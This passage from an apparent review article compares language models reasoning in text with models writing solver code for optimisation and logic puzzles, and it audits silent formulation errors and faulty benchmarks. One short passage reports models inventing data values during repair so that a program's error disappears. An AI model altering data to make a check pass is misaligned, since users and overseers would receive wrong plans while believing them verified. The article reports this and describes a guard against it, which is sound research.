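While the model was listing tours, its responses grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Just before accuracy collapsed, they stopped growing and even shrank, although the problems kept getting harder. The cap alone cannot explain this, because responses that reached it would raise the average length. Chen and colleagues liken the change to an expert who turns to a fast heuristic when an exact answer would take too much work. In the eight-city trace, the model called its method a heuristic and its 502.7 km tour the best it had found. Someone reading the steps could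 tell from this that the tour was not guaranteed to be the shortest, but a program that reads only the final number would miss it.

Models with an interpreter still switch to heuristics, but on larger problems. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on allocation and matching problems in which no pair or group should prefer to make its own arrangement. With ten participants, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code that ran the textbook algorithm, checked the result, and tried every possible allocation if the check failed. With 30 or more participants, they wrote heuristics such as random tie-breaking, and the fallback became less reliable as the problems grew.

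Some kinds of problems show no break. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fitted curves to the results of an older family of models, derived from DeepSeek-R1, on four classes of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with problem size, much as the constant-error formula for the break-even point would suggest, while output length kept growing as a power of problem size. Larger models could solve larger problems, with diminishing returns, but did not use fewer tokens. One likely reason for the smoother curves is that exact arithmetic has no approximate method worth switching to.

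### When the solver route loses

Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On small instances it did better when it reasoned in text than when it used a solver, because most of its solver code did not run.

| Share of solver programs that ran | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 23.1% | 38.1% | 83.1% | 86.4% |
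| Knapsack | 23.1% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Inventory | 35.6% | 38.1% | 92.5% | 88.8% |

A program that does not run scores zero, so this model could not average more than 23 per cent on the first two classes, however good its formulations were. Its text reasoning was not limited in this way, but its scores fell as the problems grew, and the lead soon disappeared.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on what the solver returned. The share of programs that ran rose from 23.1 to 99.6 per cent on knapsack problems, but reached only 38.1 per cent on the travelling salesman problem and hardly changed on inventory problems. They report that the trained model did better with the solver than in text at every problem size. For knapsack problems this reflects a clear gain in skill. For the other two classes, more than 60 per cent of the programs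 still failed, so the solver's advantage must be due in good part to how badly the model did in text.

Results on public benchmarks are more mixed. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 49 per cent reasoning in text and 18 per cent using a solver on IndustryOR, and 38.9 and 17.7 per cent respectively on MAMO Complex, a set of harder linear and integer problems. Both methods scored 10.2 per cent on OptMATH, a partly synthetic set. After training, the solver method scored higher on MAMO Complex (49.8 against 39.4 per cent) and OptMATH (30.7 against 25.3), but text reasoning still scored higher on IndustryOR (55 against 51). IndustryOR has only 100 problems, so that lead is four problems and could easily be chance.

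The "before" text scores of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MAMO Complex and IndustryOR are identical, to the decimal, to those of the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. This may be a copying error, in which case the small model's advantage in text on public benchmarks is overstated. For the two large models, the solver route led on all three benchmarks by 6 to 17 points.

Code failures are not limited to small models. Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, gave three general-purpose models six industrial scheduling problems to formulate and code for a constraint-programming solver. The models mostly managed the formulations, but only 14.8 per cent of the scripts from a direct request ran correctly as written. Splitting the work among several agents that could look up the solver's documentation raised this to 59.3 per cent overall,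 and to 80.6 per cent on the four simpler problems. The study varied the type of problem but not its size, and had no text-only condition, so it does not show whether text would have done better. The results suggest that whether code runs depends on how well a model knows the solver's commands, and that gaps in that knowledge can be fixed without retraining.

### Wording, objective and constraints

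Chen and colleagues changed one feature of a problem at a time to find out what, besides size, makes problems harder for the models.

The first experiment changed only the wording. It used three descriptions of the same travelling salesman instance with rising perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The easiest (13.2) was about a delivery service, and the hardest (22.6) described a shortest Hamiltonian tour over nodes in the Euclidean plane. Accuracy stayed about the same. But the hardest version also named the problem as a "canonical TSP", so a model had less to work out. The result therefore supports only the claim that technical vocabulary does no harm.

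Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, had one model repeatedly reword algorithmic problems until a panel of other models failed to solve them, while automatic checks made sure that the answers stayed the same. The problems came in pairs that differ in one detail. One problem in each pair is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method for every case, and the other has a fast method. For example, colouring a map-like network so that no neighbours match is NP-complete with three colours but has a fast method with two. Rewording lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on the NP-complete problems and by 29.6 points on the easier ones. The larger drop on the easier problems fits the idea that models rely on recognising a familiar problem before they choose a method.

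Chen and colleagues' second change in OPT-Engine was to add a constant to the objective, such as 10 kilometres of unavoidable detours on any route. This changes the value of the best plan but not the plan itself. Accuracy hardly changed in any class. This is a very mild test, though, because a constant does not alter the structure of the objective as a quantity discount or a penalty for late delivery would.

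The third change did real damage. Chen and colleagues added one or two simple constraints without adding any variables:

- In the travelling salesman problem, one road is closed, and the tour must use exactly one of two other roads.
- In the knapsack problem, the hiker must take exactly one of items 1 and 2, and taking item 3 cuts the capacity by 2 kg.
- In the inventory problem, one day has a limit on the order and another has a minimum stock.

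Accuracy dropped markedly for both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, whether they used a solver or reasoned in text. Some failed attempts left the new condition out of the formulation. A solver does not report this error, and a model reasoning in text works towards the wrong value.

This can easily happen with the closed road. Many travelling salesman formulations have a separate variable for each direction of travel, so closing the road between cities 0 and 1 requires two conditions, x₀₁ = 0 and x₁₀ = 0. If a language model writes only the first, a tour can still use the road from city 1 to city 0, and nothing in the output indicates the mistake.

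Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely on the textbook versions of these problems, which are plentiful in training data. Alternatively, each extra condition may simply be one more thing for the model to forget. The size experiments count against this explanation, because the solver route stayed at 100 per cent on larger network-flow problems with many more constraints. However, those constraints are all of the same few kinds, and a short loop in the code produces them. The trouble seems to come from conditions that apply once, to particular items, and fit no familiar pattern. Real planning problems often include many such conditions, so this is probably the study's most worrying result for practical use of the solver route.

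### An optimiser trained to answer directly

OPT-Engine makes text look hopeless beyond small sizes. Yet Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, got good plans for problems with up to 100 cities out of a small model that calls no solver. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on seven problem types:

- the travelling salesman problem
- orienteering (collect the most prize money within a distance limit)
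- vehicle routing with limited loads
- finding the largest set of unconnected points in a network (maximal independent set)
- finding the smallest set of points that touches every link (minimum vertex cover)
- two kinds of machine scheduling, flow shop and job shop.

For each type, the researchers generated 500,000 instances, used specialised solvers to produce good answers, and trained the model to write those answers straight after the question. The input also contained hints, such as each city's two nearest neighbours. After this stage the model tended to break a limit slightly to get a better value, and only 54 per cent of its orienteering routes and 59 per cent of its vehicle routes were feasible. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with rewards for meeting each constraint and for closeness to the best known value, and raised these figures to 92 and 80 per cent. At test time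 the model wrote eight answers and the system kept the best feasible one. This made every answer feasible on six of the seven types, and 94 per cent on the independent-set problem. Average gaps ranged from 1.03 per cent for flow-shop scheduling to 8.20 per cent for job-shop scheduling.

The large general models of the time did far worse on the same problems. DeepSeek-R1 produced a valid travelling salesman tour 48 per cent of the time, with an average gap of 71 per cent. On one 48-city instance it wrote more than 10,000 tokens, tried one heuristic after another, got stuck several times and gave a route that visited many cities twice.

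Chen and colleagues attribute the success of text-only optimisers, including the model of Jiang and colleagues, partly to a switch to heuristics. That explanation fits this model badly, because it writes no steps in which it could switch methods. More likely, it has learned what good answers look like from half a million examples of each type. It is also less self-sufficient than it seems, because picking the best of eight answers requires an outside program to check the constraints and compute the values.

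Its scope is also narrow. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model for each problem type, though a single model trained on all seven did nearly as well in the cases they report. The instructions describe the standard version of each problem. Nobody seems to have tested how well such a model handles an added constraint such as a closed road or a minimum stock. Changes of this kind hurt both routes in OPT-Engine.

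### The same answers under two scoring rules

The other half of Chen and colleagues' explanation holds up well: earlier studies rewarded near-optimal plans. Jiang and colleagues report the share of instances that their model solved to within 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the reference value. The figures below are for the largest instances, which have 70 to 100 points, or 15 to 20 jobs and the same number of machines.

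| Problem | Average gap | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 1.34% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Orienteering | 2.10% | 27% | 96% | 99% |
| Flow shop | 2.62% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Vertex cover | 2.35% | 38% | 87% | 100% |
| Independent set | 2.29% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Vehicle routing | 7.24% | 1% | 19% | 84% |
| Job shop | 16.25% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

On flow-shop scheduling, the model solves 99 in 100 instances with a tolerance of 5 per cent, but 6 in 100 with a tolerance of 1 per cent. OPT-Engine allows only 0.1 per cent.

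Two of the rows show exact accuracy, because in the vertex-cover and independent-set problems "within 1 per cent" means exactly optimal. The answer is a number of points, and the networks have at most 100 points, so an answer that is off by one is wrong by more than 1 per cent. The trained optimiser was exactly right in 93 and 97 per cent of cases on networks of 10 to 30 points, and in 38 and 47 per cent on the largest networks. Its exact accuracy therefore falls with size, as that of DeepSeek-V3.2 does in text, but the fall starts at much larger sizes.

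The appropriate rule depends on the purpose. A courier firm would hardly notice a route 1.3 per cent too long, but a firm that accepts such routes cannot tell from the model's answer whether the excess is 1 per cent or 16.

### Where solvers slow down

The solver approach also has a limit, which the OPT-Engine experiments did not reach. Jiang and colleagues compared their model with three earlier systems in which a language model writes solver code (LLMOPT, DRoC and ORLM), and gave each about as much time as their own model took, roughly 11 seconds. On small travelling salesman problems, LLMOPT and DRoC found the optimum every time, while Jiang's model was 0.14 per cent off on average. On large vehicle-routing problems, LLMOPT found a feasible plan in 5 per cent of cases and DRoC in 9 per cent. ORLM found one in 90 per cent, but its plans were almost three times as long as the best known.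 Jiang's model found a feasible plan every time, with a gap of 7.24 per cent.

With a standard formulation and the same time budget, Gurobi had an average gap of 35.09 per cent on vehicle routing, against 4.53 per cent for the trained model. But Gurobi did better than the model on the independent-set problem and on both kinds of scheduling. The specialised heuristic solvers that supplied the training answers did better than the model on the routing problems. A general exact solver can therefore be the wrong tool for large routing problems when an answer is needed within seconds. This does not show that a model should do without tools, since it could call a specialised routing program.

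Solving time also depends on the formulation the language model writes. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on 561 problems that each had a conventional formulation and an expert's formulation. For every model, most of the programs that returned the right value took longer to solve than the expert's version. On one production problem, in which blocks share a pool of labour, GPT-5.5's formulation took about 236 times as long to solve.

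A small example from their collection of modelling techniques shows how two correct formulations can differ. Suppose x lies between 0 and 6 and must not exceed 2 whenever a yes-or-no variable z equals 1. Both

x ≤ 2 + 8(1 − z) and x ≤ 2 + 4(1 − z)

say this correctly. But a solver begins by letting z take fractional values, and at z = ½ the first version allows x to go up to 6 and the second only up to 4. The second gives the solver a tighter estimate of what is possible, so it can often discard more of the search. On a workshop-sized problem nobody would notice the difference. On a large one it may decide whether the solver finishes. An accuracy test with a generous time limit misses this cost entirely.

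The question itself can also become too long. In OPT-Engine, the problem text contains all the numbers, so the model must read and copy them. In *MiniOpt* (2026), the numbers stay in separate files and the model writes code that loads them. A model with 3 billion parameters solved an instance with 1,620 yes-or-no variables and 3,285 constraints this way. This is only one instance, and the largest one solved did not grow steadily with model size, but it shows that the size of the data need not limit the solver route. Text-only reasoning cannot avoid this limit, because a model that does the sums itself has to read the numbers.

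### Models released in late 2026

No one seems to have published a test that enlarges optimisation problems step by step for a model released in the second half of 2026. Newer models probably make fewer errors per reasoning step, so their accuracy when reasoning in text would collapse at larger problem sizes, but how much larger is unknown.

The closest evidence comes from an October 2026 study by Sayeedi and colleagues, which tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models wrote Python programs, each of which had to pass tests that included large instances. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, solved 94.4 per cent of the problems that have a fast method and 68.4 per cent of their NP-complete counterparts. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 90.5 and 62.6 per cent. On the colouring problem, GPT-5.6 Sol solved every two-colour version and 52.4 per cent of the three-colour versions.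 The study did not increase problem size in steps or test models reasoning in text alone, so it does not show the size at which text-only reasoning fails. It does show that strong recent models writing general-purpose code still do worse when no fast exact method is known.

Runtime errors made up 44.1 per cent of the failures on the NP-complete problems, and nearly half of those errors came from code that was malformed or cut off before the end. Slow programs were not the main cause, since giving them ten times as long raised accuracy on these problems only from 28.5 to 31.9 per cent across models.

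## Audits of formulations that run but are wrong

Researchers have to examine the formulation itself to find out how often models make silent errors, such as leaving out the closed road in the OPT-Engine tests. They compare the formulation with an expert's version, test how it responds to changed numbers, or check it against the question line by line.

### Four mistakes in the workshop problem

The correct formulation of the workshop problem has three limits (40 finishing hours, 60 cutting hours and 25 tables) and gives 20 tables and 20 chairs, worth 1400. Each row below shows this formulation with a single mistake.

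| Mistake | Solver's plan | Value | Does the plan respect the real limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting limit omitted | 25 tables, 15 chairs | 1450 | No, it needs 65 cutting hours |
| Cutting hours swapped (x + 2y ≤ 60) | 25 tables, 15 chairs | 1450 | No, it needs 65 cutting hours |
| Table limit omitted | 20 tables, 20 chairs | 1400 | Yes |
| Table limit reversed (x ≥ 25) | 25 tables, 10 chairs | 1300 | Yes |

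Checking the plan against the question reveals the 65 cutting hours. It does not reveal the reversed table limit, because 25 tables and 10 chairs is a workable plan, though it earns 100 less than the best one. Comparing the value with a reference answer, as benchmarks do, catches the reversed limit but misses the omitted one.

Omitting the table limit does no harm at today's prices, but it would if a table earned more than 60. At 70, the best feasible plan is 25 tables and 10 chairs, worth 2050, while the formulation without the limit gives 30 tables, worth 2100, which exceeds the limit. A firm that reuses the program every month could get a wrong plan long after the program passed a test.

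Formulations that are too strict seem to be about as common as ones that are too loose. *ORSMT* (2026) uses an SMT solver to compare the mathematics a model writes down with its solver code, across six systems and 3,034 problems. Of the 1,905 outputs that failed the comparison, 1,114 accepted decisions that the mathematics rules out and 1,232 rejected decisions that it allows, so at least 441 did both. This comparison cannot find a mistake that the mathematics and the code share. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question requires 5B ≥ 2A and the model writes 5B ≤ 2A in both places.

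### Testing whether the answer responds

Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, devised a test that needs no reference answer. It rests on the idea that if a limit is really in the program, tightening it drastically should change the best value. A language model first reads the question and lists up to ten constraints and ten objective terms that the program ought to contain, with the number that governs each. ReLoop then changes one number at a time, for example multiplying a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100, solves the problem again and computes

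r = |new value − old value| / |old value|

If r is below 5 per cent, ReLoop treats the component as probably missing and asks the model to repair the program. If r is between 5 and 30 per cent, it only records the result. It takes a larger change, or a report that no feasible plan exists, as evidence that the constraint is there.

In the workshop example, cutting the 60 hours to 0.06 has no effect on a program that never uses them, so r is 0 and ReLoop raises a warning. ReLoop also warns about the omitted table limit, which cannot be detected from the plan or the value. Catching such omissions is the method's main attraction.

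The test misses the other two mistakes. When the cutting hours are swapped, r is 99.8 per cent and the program passes, because it has a cutting constraint, though the wrong one. When the table limit is reversed, shrinking 25 to 0.025 raises the value from 1300 to 1400, so r is 7.7 per cent and ReLoop does nothing. The direction of the change reveals this mistake, since lowering a maximum can never increase earnings, but r does not record direction. *OptiLoop* (2026), which deals with generated programs that coordinate their orders through prices, does check whether an order moves the right way when a price changes.

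ReLoop can also report a constraint as missing when it is present. If a table earned 31 instead of 40, tables would hardly be worth more than chairs, and shrinking the table limit would lower the value by only 1.6 per cent. ReLoop would then report the limit as missing.

The test also depends on a language model to identify which constraints the question requires and which number in the program is the cutting time. In ReLoop, the same model wrote the program, so it may overlook a constraint both times, particularly one that the question only implies. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) has a model list every quantity and its role before modelling starts, and a program then checks that each value appears in the question. On NL4Opt, 155 of the resulting flags were on formulations that had returned the right value. Some of these flags may come from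 mistakes in the list.

### RetailOpt-190

Most benchmarks test one kind of constraint at a time. Lian and colleagues therefore built RetailOpt-190, which has 190 stock-planning problems made from 38 templates, each with five sets of numbers. The base case has three products, five distribution centres and 20 periods. The retailer decides what to order and when, while stock ages and expires, storage and supply are limited, and a premium product can replace a basic one. Other templates add features such as minimum orders, returns and transport between sites. In pilot tests, four leading models got the direction of substitution wrong about 35 per cent of the time.

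An answer counts as right if it agrees with the reference on whether a feasible plan exists and its value is within 0.01 per cent of the reference value, or within 1 per cent for problems with discrete order sizes. The table shows the percentage of programs that ran and returned a feasible plan, followed by the percentage that were right. Each row adds one component of ReLoop to the row above. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 have since been superseded.

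| Method | Claude Opus 4.6, ran / right | DeepSeek-V3.2, ran / right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 72.1 / 22.6 | 91.1 / 0.5 |
| Four-step prompt | 93.7 / 31.1 | 53.2 / 3.7 |
| Repair of crashes and infeasible programs | 99.5 / 31.1 | 97.4 / 5.8 |
| Perturbation test | 100.0 / 31.1 | 97.4 / 5.8 |

When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered directly, 173 of its programs ran, but only one was correct. In OPT-Engine, the same model solved every network-flow problem with a solver. The contrast suggests that its success in OPT-Engine depended on the problems' familiar structure.

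Claude's rise from 22.6 to 31.1 per cent comes entirely from the prompt, which tells the model to understand the problem, write the mathematics, write the code and then check the code against the question. Peran and colleagues quote these figures correctly but credit the rise to the perturbation test, which added nothing to strict accuracy for either model. Lian and colleagues explain that the remaining errors are mostly structural ones, in which the model divides the problem up in a consistent but wrong way and the resulting program still responds plausibly when the numbers change.

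The test did better on MAMO Complex, where problems are shorter and errors are more often a single missing piece. It corrected 11 of Claude's answers and made two correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 75.4 to 79.8 per cent. It corrected four of DeepSeek's answers, raising accuracy from 60.6 to 62.6 per cent.

One of ReLoop's safeguards may limit these gains. To avoid damaging a working program, ReLoop undoes any repair that changes the value by more than 4 per cent. In the workshop example, restoring the cutting limit changes the value from 1450 to 1400, or 3.4 per cent, so ReLoop keeps the repair. If only 50 cutting hours were available, the correct value would be 1300, a change of 10.3 per cent, and ReLoop would return to the wrong program. If the software follows the published rule, it undoes repairs to the omissions that distort the answer most.

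The accuracy figures for RetailOpt-190 should also be read with caution. All five models that Lian and colleagues tested scored zero on the 20 problems about scarce resources and the 20 about extreme conditions. The reference formulation measures storage at the start of each period, before sales. If the question leaves the timing open, a model could reasonably measure storage after sales and get every problem with tight storage wrong. That could account for some of the zeros. But even with a margin of 1 per cent, direct answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 were right only 3.7 per cent of the time and those from Claude Opus 4.6 26.8 per cent, so the gap between how often formulations run and how often they are right is too wide for rounding to explain.

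A model also needs some coding skill to make silent errors, because its program has to run. When asked directly, two of the three models with 32 billion parameters produced no working programs, and the third produced them in 2.6 per cent of cases. As models get better at writing solver code, a growing share of their remaining errors will be silent.

### Scoring each part of a formulation

A formulation can be wrong even when it gives the right value, as in the aircraft-assignment case of Refai and Ahmed. They scored variables, constraints and objectives separately to find such cases. For constraints, precision is the share of the model's constraints that belong in the reference formulation, and recall is the share of the reference constraints that the model found. They also measured the numerical difference between each matched constraint and its counterpart on 100 random inputs. GPT-5, Llama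 3.1 8B and DeepSeek Math 7B, all since superseded, each formulated four problems with six prompts.

Of the 72 resulting formulations, 23 lacked at least one reference constraint, but 12 of those 23 had an optimality gap of 0.00. GPT-5 produced five of the 12. Four of these were among its six formulations of an aircraft-landing scheduling problem, and they only partly enforced the required separation between aircraft. One of its formulations of a diet problem contained 40 per cent of the constraints and still gave the optimal cost.

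Not all of these omissions matter. DeepSeek Math often left out the constraint that quantities of food cannot be negative, but Gurobi makes variables non-negative by default, so the omission probably had no effect on the code. A DeepSeek Math formulation that identified none of the right variables also has a gap of 0.00, which is hard to believe.

Refai and Ahmed report a correlation of 0.92 between numerical errors in the constraints and the optimality gap, and conclude that accurate constraints are the best predictor of a good solution. One Llama formulation has a gap of 160, while no other reported gap exceeds 1.00. That formulation alone could produce a correlation of about 0.92, so we can infer little from it about the other formulations. The study shows that incomplete formulations can give right answers, but four problems are too few to estimate how often this happens in general.

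### Why error messages do not help

Many systems let the model revise its program after seeing output from the solver or Python interpreter. This works well when the code crashes, because the error message usually identifies the line and the fault. If the code runs but the formulation is wrong, the model has no error message to act on. *SAC-Opt* (2025) likewise criticises earlier work for using solver errors to debug code without checking whether the formulation matched the meaning of the question.

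On RetailOpt-190, repairing crashes and infeasible programs enabled 84 more DeepSeek-V3.2 programs to run, but at most four of them can account for the increase in right answers. For Claude Opus 4.6, 11 more programs ran and the number of right answers stayed the same. Zhang and Luo (2025), in *OR-LLM-Agent*, found a milder version of this pattern with the reasoning models of early 2025. Their repair loop got every program to run on 83 practical problems, and 85 per cent of the answers were right, so about 12 programs ran but gave wrong answers.

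Peran and colleagues cite a survey by Xiao and colleagues for their claim that pure coding errors make up 21 to 31 per cent of failures, but the survey does not contain that figure. The share varies widely. When models were prompted directly on RetailOpt-190, programs that did not return a feasible plan made up 36 per cent of Claude's failures and 9 per cent of DeepSeek's.

Solver messages expose some formulation errors. If the constraints contradict one another, Gurobi can identify a minimal conflicting set, and ReLoop gives the model the names of the constraints in it. On IndustryOR, whose problems are simpler than those in RetailOpt-190, ReLoop's checks and repairs raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 54 to 62 per cent. Lian and colleagues attribute most of the gain to recovering failed programs.

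A model can make an error message disappear without fixing its cause. Lian and colleagues saw models invent data values during repair. For instance, a workshop plan that is infeasible with 60 cutting hours could become feasible if the model changed the 60 to 600. ReLoop now blocks repairs that overwrite the data.

### When repeated correction makes things worse

When a model reviews its own formulation without outside evidence, it is likely to repeat any misreading of the question, and it may also change something that was right. Peran and colleagues report that models swing between correct and incorrect formulations or revise code that needed no revision.

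A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose each round of review fixes a share p of the wrong formulations and spoils a share q of the right ones. After enough rounds, accuracy settles at

p / (p + q)

whatever it was at the start. If p is 10 per cent and q is 5 per cent, it settles at 67 per cent. A model that starts at 50 per cent improves, but one that starts at 85 per cent drops to 82 per cent after one round and keeps falling. These rates are illustrative, and in practice they would change from round to round, since the easiest mistakes go first. The general point still holds: the better the original formulations, the more damage a careless review can do.

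Wu and colleagues measure both effects. They call p "rescue" and q "regression", and built a repair system, OPT-Kraken, to keep regression low. To find errors, the system lists the requirements and data in the question and compares them with the mathematics and the code, without using solver messages or objective values. It compares in both directions, so it can find invented constraints as well as missing ones. For a small error, it specifies in advance which parts of the formulation the repair may change. In the example with 5B and 2A, only the inequality sign may change. The system then uses a separate check to accept or reject the new version.

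With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the repair model, OPT-Kraken raised the accuracy of formulations written without worked examples from 44.8 to 64.9 per cent across six benchmarks. It corrected 36.9 per cent of the wrong answers and made 0.6 per cent of the right ones wrong. The gains were 6 to 9 points for three systems that were more elaborate and left fewer easy errors to fix. The screening stage had flagged 94.1 per cent of the wrong answers, so most of the failures to correct them came after detection. Like the other studies, this one scores a formulation by the value it produces, so some of those counted as corrected may still be wrong.

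Some errors have no local fix. *TriVAL* (2026) patches defects such as a missing term or a wrong bound, but restarts the formulation when the choice of variables is unsuitable, because the constraints and the objective depend on that choice.

A person who knows the business can supply evidence that the model lacks. The workshop owner may be unable to read a formulation but will know that 25 tables and 15 chairs take too long to cut. *TACIT* (2026) uses such comments on solutions to correct formulations. A language model proposes what kind of component might be missing, and an optimisation step works out its numbers from the comments. In 38 test cases with deliberate errors, the system recovered a formulation equivalent to the correct one 30 times, and the best alternative did so 23 times.

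### Errors in the benchmarks

Benchmarks contain formulation errors of their own. Peran and colleagues warn that 15 to 54 per cent of benchmark annotations are wrong. The source is the audit by Xiao and colleagues, whose figures are minimums:

| Benchmark | Problems | Faulty, at least |
|---|---|---|
| MAMO Easy | 652 | 8.1% |
| ReSocratic | 605 | 16.0% |
| NLP4LP | 269 | 21.7% |
| MAMO Complex | 211 | 23.7% |
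| ComplexOR | 37 | 24.3% |
| NL4Opt | 289 | 26.4% |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 54.0% |

The lowest rate is 8 per cent, and the average over all 2,163 problems is about 18 per cent. The rates cover both faulty questions and wrong reference answers, and Xiao and colleagues do not say how many there were of each.

A separate audit for *OptiMind* (2025) found a similar result for IndustryOR. Specialists in operations research spent a month going over each benchmark four times and found errors in 50 per cent of IndustryOR and 41 per cent of OptMATH. They also found five remaining problems in a version of IndustryOR that another team had already corrected for *Solver-Informed RL* (2025). Several versions of the same benchmark are now in use, so scores from different papers may not refer to the same questions.

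When Xiao and colleagues removed the faulty problems from the benchmarks and retested the openly available methods, mostly with GPT-4o, the best score on IndustryOR was still only 42.9 per cent. GPT-4o is long superseded, but the result shows that faulty questions were not the main reason for the low scores of its time.

For comparisons between text-only reasoning and the solver route, the simplest case is that both routes fail every faulty question. If a share b of the questions is faulty, then

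measured difference = (1 − b) × true difference

Suppose the solver route is right on 80 per cent of sound questions and the text route on 60 per cent. If 54 per cent of the questions were faulty, the scores would be 37 and 28 per cent, and the lead would fall from 20 points to 9. The solver route would still be ahead, but a 9-point lead on 100 questions could easily be chance.

Some faults, however, may affect one route more than the other. *OptiMind* lists confusion between whole and fractional quantities as a common error. In the workshop variant with three cutting hours per table and 75 in all, a model reasoning in words will probably assume whole tables and answer 1370, while a solver program that does not declare integers will return 1375. The values differ by 0.36 per cent, more than the usual tolerance, so which answer counts as right depends on whether the benchmark author chose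 to allow fractional tables.

Infeasible questions may favour models that reason in text. A solver reports that no plan exists, while a model reasoning in text can miss the contradiction and give the number the author intended. A reference answer computed from a wrong formulation can instead favour models that call a solver. If the author left out the cutting limit, the recorded answer is 1450, so a model that also leaves it out is marked correct, while the correct text answer of 1400 is marked wrong.

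Nobody seems to have measured the net effect of these biases by scoring both routes before and after cleaning. Until someone does, small differences between the routes on IndustryOR are weak evidence that one is better, including the four-point lead for text that Chen and colleagues found with their trained Qwen3-4B model.

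## Experiments on translating logic and constraint puzzles for a solver

A planning benchmark can mark a correct formulation wrong because its reference answer is wrong. Constraint puzzles mostly avoid this problem, since a program can check a proposed timetable or seating plan directly against the conditions. Researchers can also vary the size of the search separately from how much of the puzzle's meaning is left implicit.

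### Where GPT-4o gained from a solver

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared text-only reasoning with solver use on five tests. Their main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced. To use a solver, GPT-4o wrote either Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the system searches for values that fit them, or Python with a library for equations or constraints. When the interpreter reported a syntax error, the model could retry up to ten times.

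Three of the tests cover school arithmetic. GSM8K has ordinary word problems, GSM-Reversed gives the answer and asks for one of the inputs, and GSM-Hard replaces numbers with large ones, a method Gao and colleagues devised. EntailmentBank gives a list of science facts and asks a question whose answer follows from combining several of them. ZebraLogic has 1,000 "Zebra" puzzles about a row of houses, each with its own owner, drink, pet and so on, and the clues allow only one arrangement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

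| Test | Text only | Prolog / Python, no example in the prompt | Prolog / Python, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 85.8 / 87.7 | – |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3 | 76.2 / 87.6 | 87.8 / 87.5 |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1 | 71.3 / 75.7 | 78.0 / 72.6 |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8 | 27.4 / – | – |
| ZebraLogic | 28.2 | 28.9 / 38.1 | 58.8 / 71.7 |

The solver route's large lead over text-only reasoning on Zebra puzzles depends mostly on the example in the prompt. Adding the example raised Python's lead from 10 points to 43.5, and Prolog only matched text-only reasoning without it. The text-only scores, which He and Wang took from another project's published results, were obtained without an example.

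The example shows the model how to copy each sentence into a comment and write its translation underneath. With the example, GPT-4o translated the clue that the artist lives somewhere to the left of the engineer as a < e and moved on to the next clue. Without it, GPT-4o tended to do part of the work itself before writing any code. In one GSM-Reversed problem, Carmen has X dollars, Samantha has 25 more than Carmen, Daisy has 50 more than Samantha, and together they have 400. Without the example, GPT-4o's program computed X as (400 − (25 + 50)) / 3, or about 108, which omits Samantha's extra 25 from Daisy's amount. With the example, it wrote one equation per sentence and left the algebra to the solver, which gives the correct answer of 100.

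The results by puzzle size show what the search costs each route. With H houses and F features, the houses can take each feature's values in H! orders, independently of the other features, so there are (H!)^F possible grids. (He and Wang print H! × F, which would give only 4,320 for the largest puzzles.)

| Houses × features | Possible grids | Text only | Python, one example | Prolog, one example |
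|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 90% |
| 4 × 4 | 331,776 | 12.5% | 75% | 72.5% |
| 5 × 5 | about 2.5 × 10^10 | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| 6 × 6 | about 1.4 × 10^17 | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |

GPT-4o reasoned from clue to clue and seldom tried a value to see whether it led to a contradiction, which larger puzzles usually require. It also misread clues. When a clue said that the science-fiction reader lives in the third house, the model concluded that Peter could not live there, although Peter could be that reader.

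The solver approach also did worse on larger puzzles. Prolog's zero scores came from programs that ran out of stack memory, so they reflect how Prolog searched rather than translation errors. The decline in Python could come from slow search, the larger number of clues to translate, or both. He and Wang do not separate these causes.

CodeLlama-13B, a weaker, small code-writing model from 2023, gained from the solver even on easy problems. It answered 22.1 per cent of GSM8K correctly in text and 38.9 per cent with Python. On the hard Zebra puzzles, it reached 20 per cent with Python and one example, more than twice GPT-4o's 8.9 per cent in text.

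### A rule that the question leaves out

On EntailmentBank, reasoning in text scored 54 points higher. One question lists 25 facts and asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years. Reasoning in text, GPT-4o picked out two facts, that light-years are a unit of distance and that stars lie light-years apart. It answered "the distance between stars".

The model turned all 25 sentences into Prolog facts and then wrote a rule for the answer. A measurement M qualifies if light-years measure length, light-years measure distance, and M is a measure of how far an object moves. The first two conditions are true for any M, and only "distance moved" and "distance travelled" satisfy the third, so by this rule a car journey is best expressed in light-years. The program includes the fact about stars, but the rule doesn't use it.

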